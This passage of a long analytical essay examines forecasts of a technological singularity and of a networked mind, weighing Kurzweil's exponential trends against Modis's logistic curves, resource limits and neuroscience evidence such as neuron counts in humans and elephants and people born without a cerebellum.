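| Doubling every year | 2023 | 2056 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 2034 | 2084 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 2046 | 2112 |

The earlier date does not need growth to accelerate, as long as it does not slow down. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a Substack essay, Kurzweil's own data for 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of the projection. That means a doubling about every 18 months from the formula's starting point, which is still very fast but moves the later date by 35 years.

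Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, partly through tiny robots in the brain, until most of our intelligence is non-biological. So even if his date of 2045 is right, the result he predicts is not a separate successor. He insists that the resulting civilisation will still be human, but readers may reasonably disagree, particularly if some people decline to merge.

### Will the next curve arrive on time?

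Kurzweil predicts that individual measures of progress will level off, so a plateau in one of them doesn't count against his position. Processor clock speeds, for instance, almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers put several processors on one chip and computing kept getting cheaper. Anyone who judged progress in computing by clock speed alone would have declared the trend over too early.

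But this means he needs a reason to expect the next curve, and to expect it soon. In the example of twenty-year methods, if one successor comes ten years late and nothing improves in the meantime, every later date is delayed by ten years. A few such delays would make a forecast of 2029 wrong.

Kurzweil gives three reasons for confidence: better tools help engineers find the next method, growing revenues pay for the search, and computing is still far from its physical limits. In 2012 he estimated that computing per dollar could improve trillions-fold. The first two reasons justify expecting people to look hard for the next method. The third shows only that there may be one to find, not when anyone will get closer to those limits.

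The historical record is also short, since five methods give only four transitions. In 2001 Kurzweil thought three-dimensional circuits would be the sixth method and was enthusiastic about carbon nanotubes. By 2012 he pointed to chips that stacked components in layers and said the sixth method was under way, but those chips were still integrated circuits. If an improved version of the old method can count as the new one, it is hard to say what would show that the new method was late.

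Some technologies have gone a long time without a new growth curve. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a LessWrong post, the reviewer suspects Kurzweil of cherry-picking his examples, and a commenter objects that the charge needs specific cases. Passenger aircraft are one such case. Jets made airliners much faster than propellers had, and Concorde then flew at twice the speed of sound. But airlines retired it in 2003, and passengers today travel at about the speed they did in the 1960s. The tools had improved and there was money to be made, but the faster aircraft cost too much to run.

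Kurzweil could reply that an aeroplane is not an information technology. In his 2012 reply to Modis, he limited his law to information technologies and dismissed national income as irrelevant. Yet in 2001 he wrote that the law applied to "all of technology", and in 2005 he included the size of the economy among his examples of accelerating growth. The narrower version fits the evidence better, but it has a weaker claim to be a law, because a general tendency of evolution should apply to aeroplanes too.

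Modis objects that a series of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. His example is the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which took three centuries and came in four waves. Each wave began after the last had slowed, but the series still ended because there are a limited number of stable elements. Kurzweil correctly answers that computing has already passed through several methods without slowing, but the same was true of the discovery of elements after the third wave.

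### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil also traces the acceleration back to the origin of life. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each important event happened against the time until the next one. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

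A historian can produce a straight line on such a chart just by listing more events from recent times. If the listed events happened 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, the gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. Each gap is half the time from the earlier event to the present, so plotting the gaps against that time on two logarithmic axes gives a straight line. A historian who favored recent events in the same way a century ago would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking toward zero in the 1920s.

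Kevin Kelly made a similar criticism in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", citing the blogger Kevin Drum, who had extended the line. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He is right, because an exponential trend gives a straight line only when the time axis is linear. But if extending the line is invalid, the chart cannot help to date the Singularity and can show at most that events have become more frequent.

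Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. Modis pointed out in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that an exponential curve has no knee. The apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. Kurzweil may still be right that growth has larger consequences at 10 million nodes than at 10,000, but that depends on what the nodes do, which the shape of the curve cannot show.

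To show that the pattern did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Modis had collected the data himself, and his objections are specific:

- Only twelve of the lists were independent.
- One list came to him without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists influenced both.
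- The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others, which Kurzweil counted as another source.
- One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.
- Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Specialists had compiled most of the others and covered only the periods they studied.

The pattern would remain without the duplicates. Modis found an "unambiguous crowding of milestones in recent times" when he grouped 302 events into 28 clusters. But twelve independent lists are still the work of people living at about the same time, who may all remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis raised this possibility himself after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

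His measure of change makes the problem worse. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next, so a shorter gap means more change by definition. In his list, 123 years separate the Industrial Revolution from modern physics, and 45 years separate the cluster containing DNA and the transistor from the Internet, so the later cluster counts as 2.7 times as much change. The figure would have been different if he had listed DNA and the transistor separately.

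Modis then extended the exponential trend in his data, which gave new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. Writing in 2012, he saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone and preferred a logistic curve. This is only weak evidence against continued acceleration, because people often recognise a milestone years later and may never agree on it.

In his 2012 reply, Kurzweil defends his arguments from successive S-curves and the price of computing, but does not address the quality of the milestone data. The computing data do not depend on the milestones, so they would still support his case if the milestone data were unreliable. But they cover only about a century of one industry, so without the milestones he has much less support for his claim that the law has operated since life began.

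### From cheaper computing to greater intelligence

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached similar conclusions from computing power alone. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI progress tends to keep pace with researchers' access to faster hardware. He expected cheap machines with the power of a human brain in the 2020s.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimates the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplies by 100,000 and gets 10^14 instructions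 per second.

This is a sensible way to get a first estimate, since the retina and the program do comparable work. But it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programs for planning or conversation would be as efficient as programs for finding edges. Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times higher if one calculation counts as one instruction. That difference is nearly eight doublings, which would take more than eleven years at 18 months each.

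Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, tested whether hardware is enough by converting Moravec's estimate into prices. She found that hardware equivalent to a brain had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, and cost around $3 an hour by 2015. She concluded that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun, but it had not. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Moravec had extended his own forecast by 2009 and expected the gap to take another 20 to 30 years to close.

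The revolution did not arrive by 2015, but this does not refute the link between hardware and ability, since researchers may need years of cheap computing before they discover what to do with it. However, such a delay adds a second waiting time to the forecast, and we cannot predict its length from the price of hardware.

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, with the help of scanners whose resolution was improving exponentially. Better scans give more data about the brain, but they do not necessarily improve people's understanding of it to the same degree. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and they still cannot fully explain its behaviour.

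In 2012 Kurzweil also offered evidence that software improves exponentially. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The speedup is an impressive counterexample to the claim that software never improves. But it is weak evidence about when someone will first solve an unsolved problem, because this problem was precisely defined and people already knew how to solve it slowly.

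The language models of the 2020s came mainly from training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and owed little to brain scans. This is closer to Moravec's expectation that ability would follow computing power than to Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI could still prove roughly right, but the software would then have come from a method whose progress he did not chart.

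## The case that growth levels off

The LessWrong reply to Kinnon told him to stop looking at the exponential graph and "consider where it needs to level off". This is the usual objection to forecasts from growth curves. A network's growth slows as it runs short of things it needs, such as people who are not yet online, money, electricity and places to put the machines. Anyone who extends the early curve assumes that nothing important will run short before the forecast date, but the early curve gives very little evidence about whether that is true.

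### The logistic curve

The simplest model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic equation:

**dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)**

Here *N* is the size of the network, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate while the network is still tiny. Without the bracket, the equation describes exponential growth. The bracket is the share of the ceiling that is still unfilled. When *N* is 1% of *K*, the bracket equals 0.99, so the network grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and nobody would notice. At half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and near the ceiling it approaches zero. For a network that starts at size *N*₀, the solution is

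**N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))**

Suppose a network starts at 1 and *r* is 0.3 a year. At first it grows by about 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 48 | 83 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 30 | 99 | 890 | 8,103 |

The highest figure is only 3.5% above the lowest in year 5, but five times the lowest in year 20. Counts of users or computers are rarely accurate to within 3.5%, so an analyst could fit all three curves to the first five years and have no reason to prefer one.

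Modis calculated that when a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher than the curve, a gap he thinks most people would agree is large enough to tell the two apart. With a ceiling of 100 this happens in year 9 of the example, and with a ceiling of 1,000 in year 17. So an analyst who sees no slowdown can infer that the ceiling is probably at least seven or eight times the present size, though it could be a million times. Even the minimum is uncertain, because the analyst has to estimate *r* from the same data.

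Modis went further. He concluded that anything that already seriously affects society can grow only about another tenfold, because he assumed that a growth process cannot have such effects until it has reached roughly a tenth of its final size. He gave three examples in which serious effects began at 7% to 13% of the final size: American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and the world's population. But he had to assume the final sizes to calculate those percentages, and for transistors the final size was itself a forecast.

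### How uncertain a fitted ceiling is

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested how accurately a logistic fit estimates the ceiling of an S-curve. They fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data, varying the accuracy of the data points and how much of the curve they covered. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence.

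That is good accuracy, but an analyst gets it only after seeing half the curve. A logistic curve grows fastest in absolute terms at half its ceiling, and by then its percentage growth rate has already fallen by half. Kinnon's forecast required knowing the ceiling long before that point.

The errors are much larger when the data cover less of the curve. In 2012 Modis fitted a logistic curve to the world's population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, to be reached by about 2700. He put the uncertainty at up to 75% either way, a range of about 0.4 to 3.1 trillion. He also wrote that the population had reached 23% of this ceiling, which cannot be right, since 6 billion is only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion.

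Even the range of 75% leaves out the largest source of error, which is that the forecaster may have chosen the wrong stretch of history. In a later paper, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) fitted a logistic curve to the population since 1950 and found that growth was fastest in 1997, when there were about 5.9 billion people. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so the ceiling should be about 12 billion. Modis thus used the same kind of curve for the same population and got two ceilings that differ by a factor of nearly 150. The published error ranges do not cover this because they assume that all the data lie on one logistic curve.

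Modis, who had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves by 2007, warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitting programs are generally biased toward a low ceiling, and that errors in the data make the bias worse. To compensate, he usually fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though within the error he expected. A critic who fits an S-curve and predicts that growth will soon end is therefore more likely to place the end too early than too late.

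Modis also set conditions for using the curve. Something should be multiplying and competing for a limited resource or, failing that, the data should already follow a large part of an S-curve. Forecasters must still decide what to count. For Microsoft, Modis fitted one curve to quarterly revenue and another to cumulative revenue, and the two forecasts were dramatically different. The first assumes that the company will last, and the second that it will come and go like a product. He could not tell from the revenue figures alone which assumption was right.

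### When a slowdown is not the end

A logistic fit always has a ceiling because the formula contains one. But real growth can slow and then continue exponentially at a lower rate. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) showed this with the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain.

In their model, people who could catch the disease enter confinement at one rate and leave at another, while infected people infect others until they recover or die. If confinement is strict enough, the number of cases peaks and falls. If it is less strict, growth slows for a while, then becomes exponential again until the virus runs out of people to infect. Growth slows at first in both cases, so a slowdown does not show whether exponential growth will resume.

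Castro and colleagues fitted the model to the number of active cases reported each day from 1 to 29 March 2020. A range of values for the model's rates fitted the data well, but only 26% of them led to a peak. The actual peak came around 18 April. This is consistent with the forecast, since events with a 26% chance often happen, and the government also tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended. As this episode illustrates, a ceiling is also hard to forecast because people may change the conditions in response to the growth.

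The median values from the fit imply that cases doubled every 1.7 days before confinement and would eventually double every 31 days under it. Someone watching the doubling time lengthen that much could easily conclude that the epidemic was nearly over, although in the model it would keep growing exponentially.

The researchers then tested whether better data would help. They used their model to generate complete, error-free case data from those median values, so they knew that confinement would fail. When they fitted the model to the growth phase of these data, its forecasts still varied widely and gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Even three weeks after the real peak, their estimates of when Spain would drop below 1,000 cases spanned about three months.

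As with a virus, the Internet's spread depends partly on the people it has already reached, and governments and companies change the conditions along the way. Kinnon therefore could not infer from early growth that it would continue to the threshold, nor can a critic infer from a slowdown that it will stop short.

### Modis's S-curve of change

Modis argued that technological change as a whole, and not only single technologies, follows a logistic curve and that we are living near its midpoint. His evidence is his 28 clusters of milestones. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he reported that an exponential and a logistic curve fit these milestones about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the most recent point. The logistic curve put the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146, while the exponential put five between 2009 and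 2021. Modis had seen none of those five, and concluded that the logistic curve was right.

In his 2025 paper, Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023, with ChatGPT and its rivals, as a milestone comparable to the Internet. It came ten years earlier than his logistic curve had forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential one had, so by his own reckoning neither curve predicted the date well. He then refitted the logistic curve to 128 events, starting with the domestication of fire. ChatGPT supplied 25 of these events, which he checked and edited. The new forecast puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

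He expects a gap of 27 to 29 years after AI, about as long as the gap between the Internet and AI. His theory therefore predicts no noticeable slowdown until the second half of the century, and nobody can test it before then. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the history of such predictions, calls him the nearest thing the Singularity's opponents have to a protagonist, and says his belief in S-curves deserves the same scrutiny as the belief in exponentials.

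Modis also has a theoretical argument. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the mixture is easy to describe at the start and at the end, and most complex about halfway through. Modis thinks the complexity of the human world will rise and fall in the same way. But a closed cup of coffee loses its complexity because nothing enters it, whereas the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun. Modis himself calls the world of his milestones an open system, so the coffee analogy gives little reason to think that complexity is peaking now.

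His most useful idea may be a way to locate an overall ceiling without fitting a curve to find it. When many small S-curves make up a larger one, the small curves last longest around the middle and get shorter towards the end. By his calculation, a technology whose generations now last only 30% as long as they once did is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would take the shorter generations as a sign that progress is speeding up. The size of the improvements can settle which of them is right, since near a ceiling each new generation should also improve less on the one before. If the generations get shorter while the improvements stay as large as ever, Kurzweil has the better explanation.

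### Limits on resources and on intelligence

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil bases his argument on matter and energy rather than milestones. In his book *Growth* (2019), he surveys living things, machines, cities and economies, and argues that exponential growth is always temporary. Material growth on a finite planet has to end, and in his view doing more with less can only postpone the end. This limit also applies to the Internet, because every server uses materials and power and gives off heat.

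This argument establishes beyond reasonable doubt that growth has a ceiling, but not that the ceiling is anywhere near the threshold. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use could double thirteen times before it matched the sunlight. Kinnon's network needed 2.7 doublings to reach his figure for the brain, or 5.4 to reach the usual one. Expensive power stations, slow permits and local shortages would limit growth long before energy use reached that level. These economic and political limits are much more relevant, but a critic who relies on them has to estimate them one by one.

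Kevin Kelly changed sides ten years after his forecast for the One Machine. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI would arrive soon and said that there was no evidence for any of them. The first was that AI is already "getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate". He accepted that the resources people put into AI were growing exponentially, but he could find no sign that its output was. The AI experts he asked told him that they had no way to measure intelligence and that it was not growing exponentially anyway.

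Kelly wrote before the large language models of the 2020s, so his evidence is out of date. The lack of a measure also weakened his own case, because without one nobody can show that machine intelligence is not growing exponentially. But the distinction between inputs and outputs is a good one, because many forecasts treat charts of inputs, such as computing power or spending, as charts of ability.

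Kelly also asked Kurzweil, who answered that AI improves one level at a time and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. He was still comfortable with 2029 because AI was not many levels away from the human cortex. This is a fair defence of the date, since slow, steady progress can also reach a threshold, but it makes the date depend more on growth continuing. If each level takes ten times as much computing as the last, and computing levels off at a hundred times its present amount, AI will gain only two more levels unless the algorithms improve.

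Another of the five assumptions was that intelligence can increase without limit. Kelly pointed out that temperature, speed and space are all finite as far as science knows, and asked why humans could not already be at the maximum. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, because a human brain has to pass through a birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, and neither restriction applies to a data centre. He is more convincing when he says that thinking is only one part of research. Experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter is, which limits how quickly a superhuman machine could develop new technology. Kelly admitted that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity was greater than zero.

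### Ceilings that came too early

How much does a ceiling matter if it exists but lies above the threshold? For a network that starts out small, the delay compared with pure exponential growth is approximately

**delay = −ln(1 − threshold/ceiling) / r**

If the ceiling is twice the threshold, the delay is one doubling time. If it is five times the threshold, the delay is about a third of a doubling time. In the example with *r* = 0.3, exponential growth reaches a threshold of 200 after 17.7 years. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth takes 18.4 years to reach the threshold, and with a ceiling of 100 it never does. The objection that growth levels off is therefore decisive when the ceiling is below the threshold and nearly irrelevant when the ceiling is several times higher. Pointing out that all exponential growth ends does not establish which case applies.

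Critics who named a ceiling have often put it too low. Predictions of the end of Moore's law are the best-known example. By Modis's account, Gordon Moore expected five more generations of chips in 1995, and years later he still expected three more, with an end around 2015. From those three generations, Modis reasoned in 2012 that the number of transistors on a chip would grow at most eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, which would make the ceiling about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion, nearly four times as many. The comparison is rough because the two chips do different jobs. Growth between them was somewhat slower than a doubling every two years, so Moore's law had slowed down, as Modis expected.

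Modis made a similar mistake about the Internet itself. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he declared that the boom was over and that significant growth outside the United States and Europe was a couple of decades away. In 2012 he put the ceilings on Internet use at 72% of the population in the United States, about 67% in the European Union and 33% in the rest of the world, the last to be reached in ten years. He expected a new wave of growth, but only after a lull of about a decade.

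There was no such lull. According to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), a press release from the United Nations telecommunications agency, about 6 billion people, or three-quarters of the world, were online in 2025. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union was online, some 70% of people elsewhere must have been too, more than twice his ceiling. The ceilings for rich countries were also too low. ITU's figure for high-income countries was 94%, according to Creamer Media's *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*.

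In a third case, Modis fitted a logistic curve to all the crude oil that the United States had ever produced, and the fit looked excellent. On such a curve, yearly production peaks halfway and then falls for good. Production did peak in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades. But companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 production passed its 1970 record. The limit was real, but it applied to the old way of drilling, and a new S-curve began when the method changed.

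Logistic forecasts do sometimes succeed. Modis fitted a curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when many people feared that the disease would go on spreading exponentially. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and later data followed it closely until the mid-1990s, after which AIDS deaths declined. People do not always break through a predicted ceiling, and an enthusiast who assumes that they will is extrapolating again. Still, the record shows that a good fit to past data is weak evidence about where the ceiling lies.

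### Where a ceiling could come from

A sceptic therefore needs to estimate the ceiling from something other than the growth curve. This is easy for Internet users, because there cannot be more users than people. The reply to Kinnon was effective for this reason, and it would have worked just as well if user growth had shown no sign of slowing.

Nothing so simple limits devices, transistors or calculations per second. An estimate of how many the planet's resources would allow gives only an upper limit, and growth can end well below it for lack of interest. In 1979 the physicist Cesare Marchetti calculated that the Earth could carry about a trillion people, taking account of resources, energy, housing and the environment. The population will probably stop growing at around a hundredth of that. Modis's explanation is that as people become richer, they find other things they would rather do than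 have children.

A useful estimate has to identify what will run short first and how much of it there is. Suppose companies spend 1% of the world's economic output on a network, and their spending doubles every three years. After 6.6 doublings, or about twenty years, they would be spending everything the world produces, so the growth in spending must slow well before then. This firm limit on spending doesn't depend on fitting a curve. But if the price of a node keeps falling, the same money buys more nodes every year, and the network can keep growing after spending levels off. The sceptic therefore also has to estimate how far the price can fall.

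## The case that organisation, not size, makes a mind

Even if the network keeps growing until it has more parts than the brain, whichever parts one counts, the mind premise could still be false. Many critics think that a mind depends on how its parts are arranged and on the process that arranged them. If they are right, adding parts without such a process makes the network bigger but does not make it a mind.

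### Hot water and blind search

The LessWrong commenter who told Kinnon to look for the ceiling also objected to his point about processing power. The commenter wrote that even supercomputers could not decently simulate the movement of each molecule in a cup of tea for one second, yet nobody concludes from this that the tea can think.

A cup of tea has about 10^25 molecules, roughly a hundred trillion times as many as a brain has neurons. The molecules move constantly, and each attracts its neighbours. Tea therefore easily meets Mayer-Kress and Barczys's conditions on nodes, links and activity, and fails only their fourth, on the type of link. A defender of Kinnon can fairly answer that the Internet carries messages while the molecules only jostle each other, but the argument then depends on what the parts do rather than how many there are.

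The commenter also objected that no selection pressure pushes Internet users to organise themselves into a brain. Evolution and learning shaped our own brains. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals with badly wired brains tended to leave fewer offspring, and within each lifetime, learning adjusts the synapses. There is only one Internet, and it has no offspring. Companies compete on it, and the unsuccessful ones disappear, but a company succeeds by offering what people will pay for or look at, which it can do without making the network as a whole any better at thinking.

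A second commenter thought the Internet's existing hardware could probably run a superhuman mind with the right software. But they called the lack of selection pressure "devastating", because without a way to search for such a mind, the chance that people had already found one by chance was infinitesimal.

A network of just twenty nodes has 190 possible links, each present or absent, so it can be arranged in 2^190, or about 10^57, ways. If only one arrangement in a billion billion billion did anything clever, a network that grew without testing its arrangements would almost certainly not find one that did. Nobody knows the real proportion, so calling it "infinitesimal" is a guess. Evolution found a working arrangement without foresight, but it tested an enormous number of animals to do so.

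The first commenter suggested that people might form something like a brain if everyone played a game in which they passed on signals as neurons do. The philosopher Ned Block had described a similar case in 1978, with the population of China playing the neurons, to question whether such a system would have experiences.

The game would be slow. If each of a brain's 10^14 synapses passes one signal a second and eight billion people share the work, each person must handle 12,500 signals for every second of the brain's time. At one signal a second, that takes about three and a half hours. The players would also need instructions, which recruiting more people would not provide. The second commenter pointed out that the game would have to copy an existing brain or one that somebody had designed, and the first agreed that nobody could yet map a brain in that much detail.

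### Telephones and the missing ingredient

In *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick denies that the world's telephone network, even with its billions of switches, will ever "wake up" at some critical density. He considers extra television channels, more mobile phone cells and newly connected countries "merely additive". He did think, however, that AI programs on very fast machines might wake up.

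He gives no reason for the denial, but one could be that a telephone exchange connects one caller to another and delivers the call unchanged, whereas a neuron combines signals from thousands of others. Adding more exchanges does not change what each one does. The argument is weaker against the Internet, since many of the computers on it combine and transform what they receive.

Broderick also reports that Dan Clemmensen expected people and the Internet together to reach a critical mass, perhaps around 2006. The combined system would then start correcting its own defects and improving its own programs. Unlike Kinnon, Clemmensen included a process that improves the network's organisation, but he did not explain why a large number of users and machines should start it.

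In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of the book, he counted the Internet among the networks that might become one. The improvements he had in mind were better communication channels, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways to pool information, none of which requires a network to add members.

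Bostrom also asked whether the Internet might become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). He considered the objection that machine intelligence could hardly arise by accident when engineers find it so hard to build on purpose. He replied that it need not be an accident. Many people might spend years improving search algorithms, data formats and software agents until the network lacked only one crucial ingredient. Once someone added it, the system could "blaze up with superintelligence".

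Like Kinnon's phase transition, this would be a sudden change in a large network. But in Bostrom's version, size only makes the change more dramatic once it starts. The timing depends on when somebody finds the ingredient, and the number of computers is no guide to that. Bostrom also acknowledged that this path merges with ordinary AI research. The commenters on *SRG 4* reached the same point. One doubted that organisations could become much more intelligent than they already are, another answered that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit, and a third said that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

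### What "emergence" explains

People who expect the Internet to become a mind often say that the mind will emerge. In a 2007 essay, reproduced as Read the Sequences' *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" as if that explained it. Almost everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so the label fits a market crash as well as a mind. He accepted the verb in statements such as "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", where physicists have a detailed model of how this happens.

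He proposed testing a sentence by deleting the word "emergent", or by replacing it with "magical", and seeing whether you know any less about how the thing behaves. Kinnon's "emergent non-biological cognitive entity" does badly on both tests. Without "emergent", the prediction is still of the same entity, at the same time and for the same reasons.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a LessWrong post, defends the word "emergence". To call consciousness emergent is to claim that it arises from interactions among parts that are not conscious. Some people deny this, so the word is informative. However, the claim is only that interactions matter, and Kinnon needs to know which interactions and how many.

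Yudkowsky's standard is not impossibly high, because mathematicians have met it for networks. Around 1960, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied what happens when one adds links at random among a very large number of nodes. If the nodes have fewer than one link each on average, the network consists of small separate clusters. Above an average of one, a single giant cluster appears. The share of nodes it contains, *S*, satisfies

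**S = 1 − e^(−cS)**

where *c* is the average number of links per node. At *c* = 0.5, the largest cluster among a million nodes has only a few dozen members. At *c* = 1.5, the giant cluster contains about 58% of the nodes, and at *c* = 2 about 80%.

This threshold is real, and it supports Kinnon's general idea that a network can change abruptly as it grows. But the change depends on the average number of links per node, which is the same at the threshold for a network of a million nodes as for one of a billion. Crossing the threshold also only allows a signal to reach most of the network, and nobody has derived a comparable threshold for thinking.

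### Where the neurons are

Without such a derivation, the natural place to look for the threshold is the number of neurons in the brain. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009), which used a method called the isotropic fractionator. The researcher dissolves brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, stirs the liquid to spread them evenly, and counts those in a small sample. A stain that attaches to most neurons, but not to other cells, distinguishes the two.

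The average was 86.1 billion neurons, but it rests on only four brains, all from men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that the data are compatible with a true average from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with the true average likely between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely found no convincing explanation for the difference, though sex, age, brain weight and undetected errors in the method are all possible.

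The individual counts matter more for the threshold claim than the averages do. They ranged from about 62 to 95 billion neurons, and none of the nine people had a cognitive impairment. So one person can have about 50% more neurons than another, and both have ordinary human minds. Among the women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons.

The brain's neurons are also unevenly distributed. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head, has 69 billion, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. That is 80% of the brain's neurons in 10% of its mass. The cerebral cortex, which handles much of language, planning and perception, has only about 16 billion.

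Kinnon's figure of 13 billion neurons is reasonable for the cortex alone. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, cites three studies with average cortical counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each, some people had at least twice as many as others. Defending his figure by saying that only the cortex matters would concede his critics' main point, because it would exclude four-fifths of the brain's neurons on the basis of what they do and how they are wired.

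### People without a cerebellum

A few people are born without a cerebellum, and their cases help show whether a person can think without its 69 billion neurons. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes an accountant who saw a doctor about back pain at 55. Scans showed no trace of a cerebellum. She had had poor balance all her life, with many falls and broken bones, and her speech was hoarse and slurred. Doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy when she was two, long before anyone scanned her head. The other patient, a retired mechanic of 70, had left school after the fifth grade and had severely slurred speech.

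*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who could not speak intelligibly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven. She had a mild mental impairment and never went to school, but was married and had a daughter.

The cerebellum does contribute to thought. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call the stories of people who function perfectly without one a "neuromyth", because every well-studied case involved both motor and cognitive impairments. They think the cerebellum makes thought faster and more accurate and helps the cortex learn, much as it coordinates movement without being needed to produce it. The case study *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* mentions high mortality, so the surviving patients may be unusually mild cases. It also says that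 the behavioural data are few and inconsistent.

Even so, these patients are strong evidence against a threshold in the total number of neurons. Nobody has counted their neurons, but if the rest of the brain has the usual number, they have about 17 billion. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, a chimpanzee has about 28 billion and a gorilla about 33 billion. So the accountant among these patients probably has fewer neurons than either animal.

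### The elephant's 257 billion

Elephants are the opposite case. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the isotropic fractionator to count the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human brain, and had three times as many neurons.

| | Whole brain | Cerebellum | Cerebral cortex |
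|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 86 billion | 69 billion | 16 billion |
| Human without a cerebellum (inferred) | 17 billion | none | 16 billion |
| African elephant (one animal) | 257 billion | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

About 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in its cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that it needs them to process signals from its trunk and the very low-pitched sounds that elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex had more than twice the mass of a human one but only a third as many neurons, because its neurons were larger and much more thinly spread.

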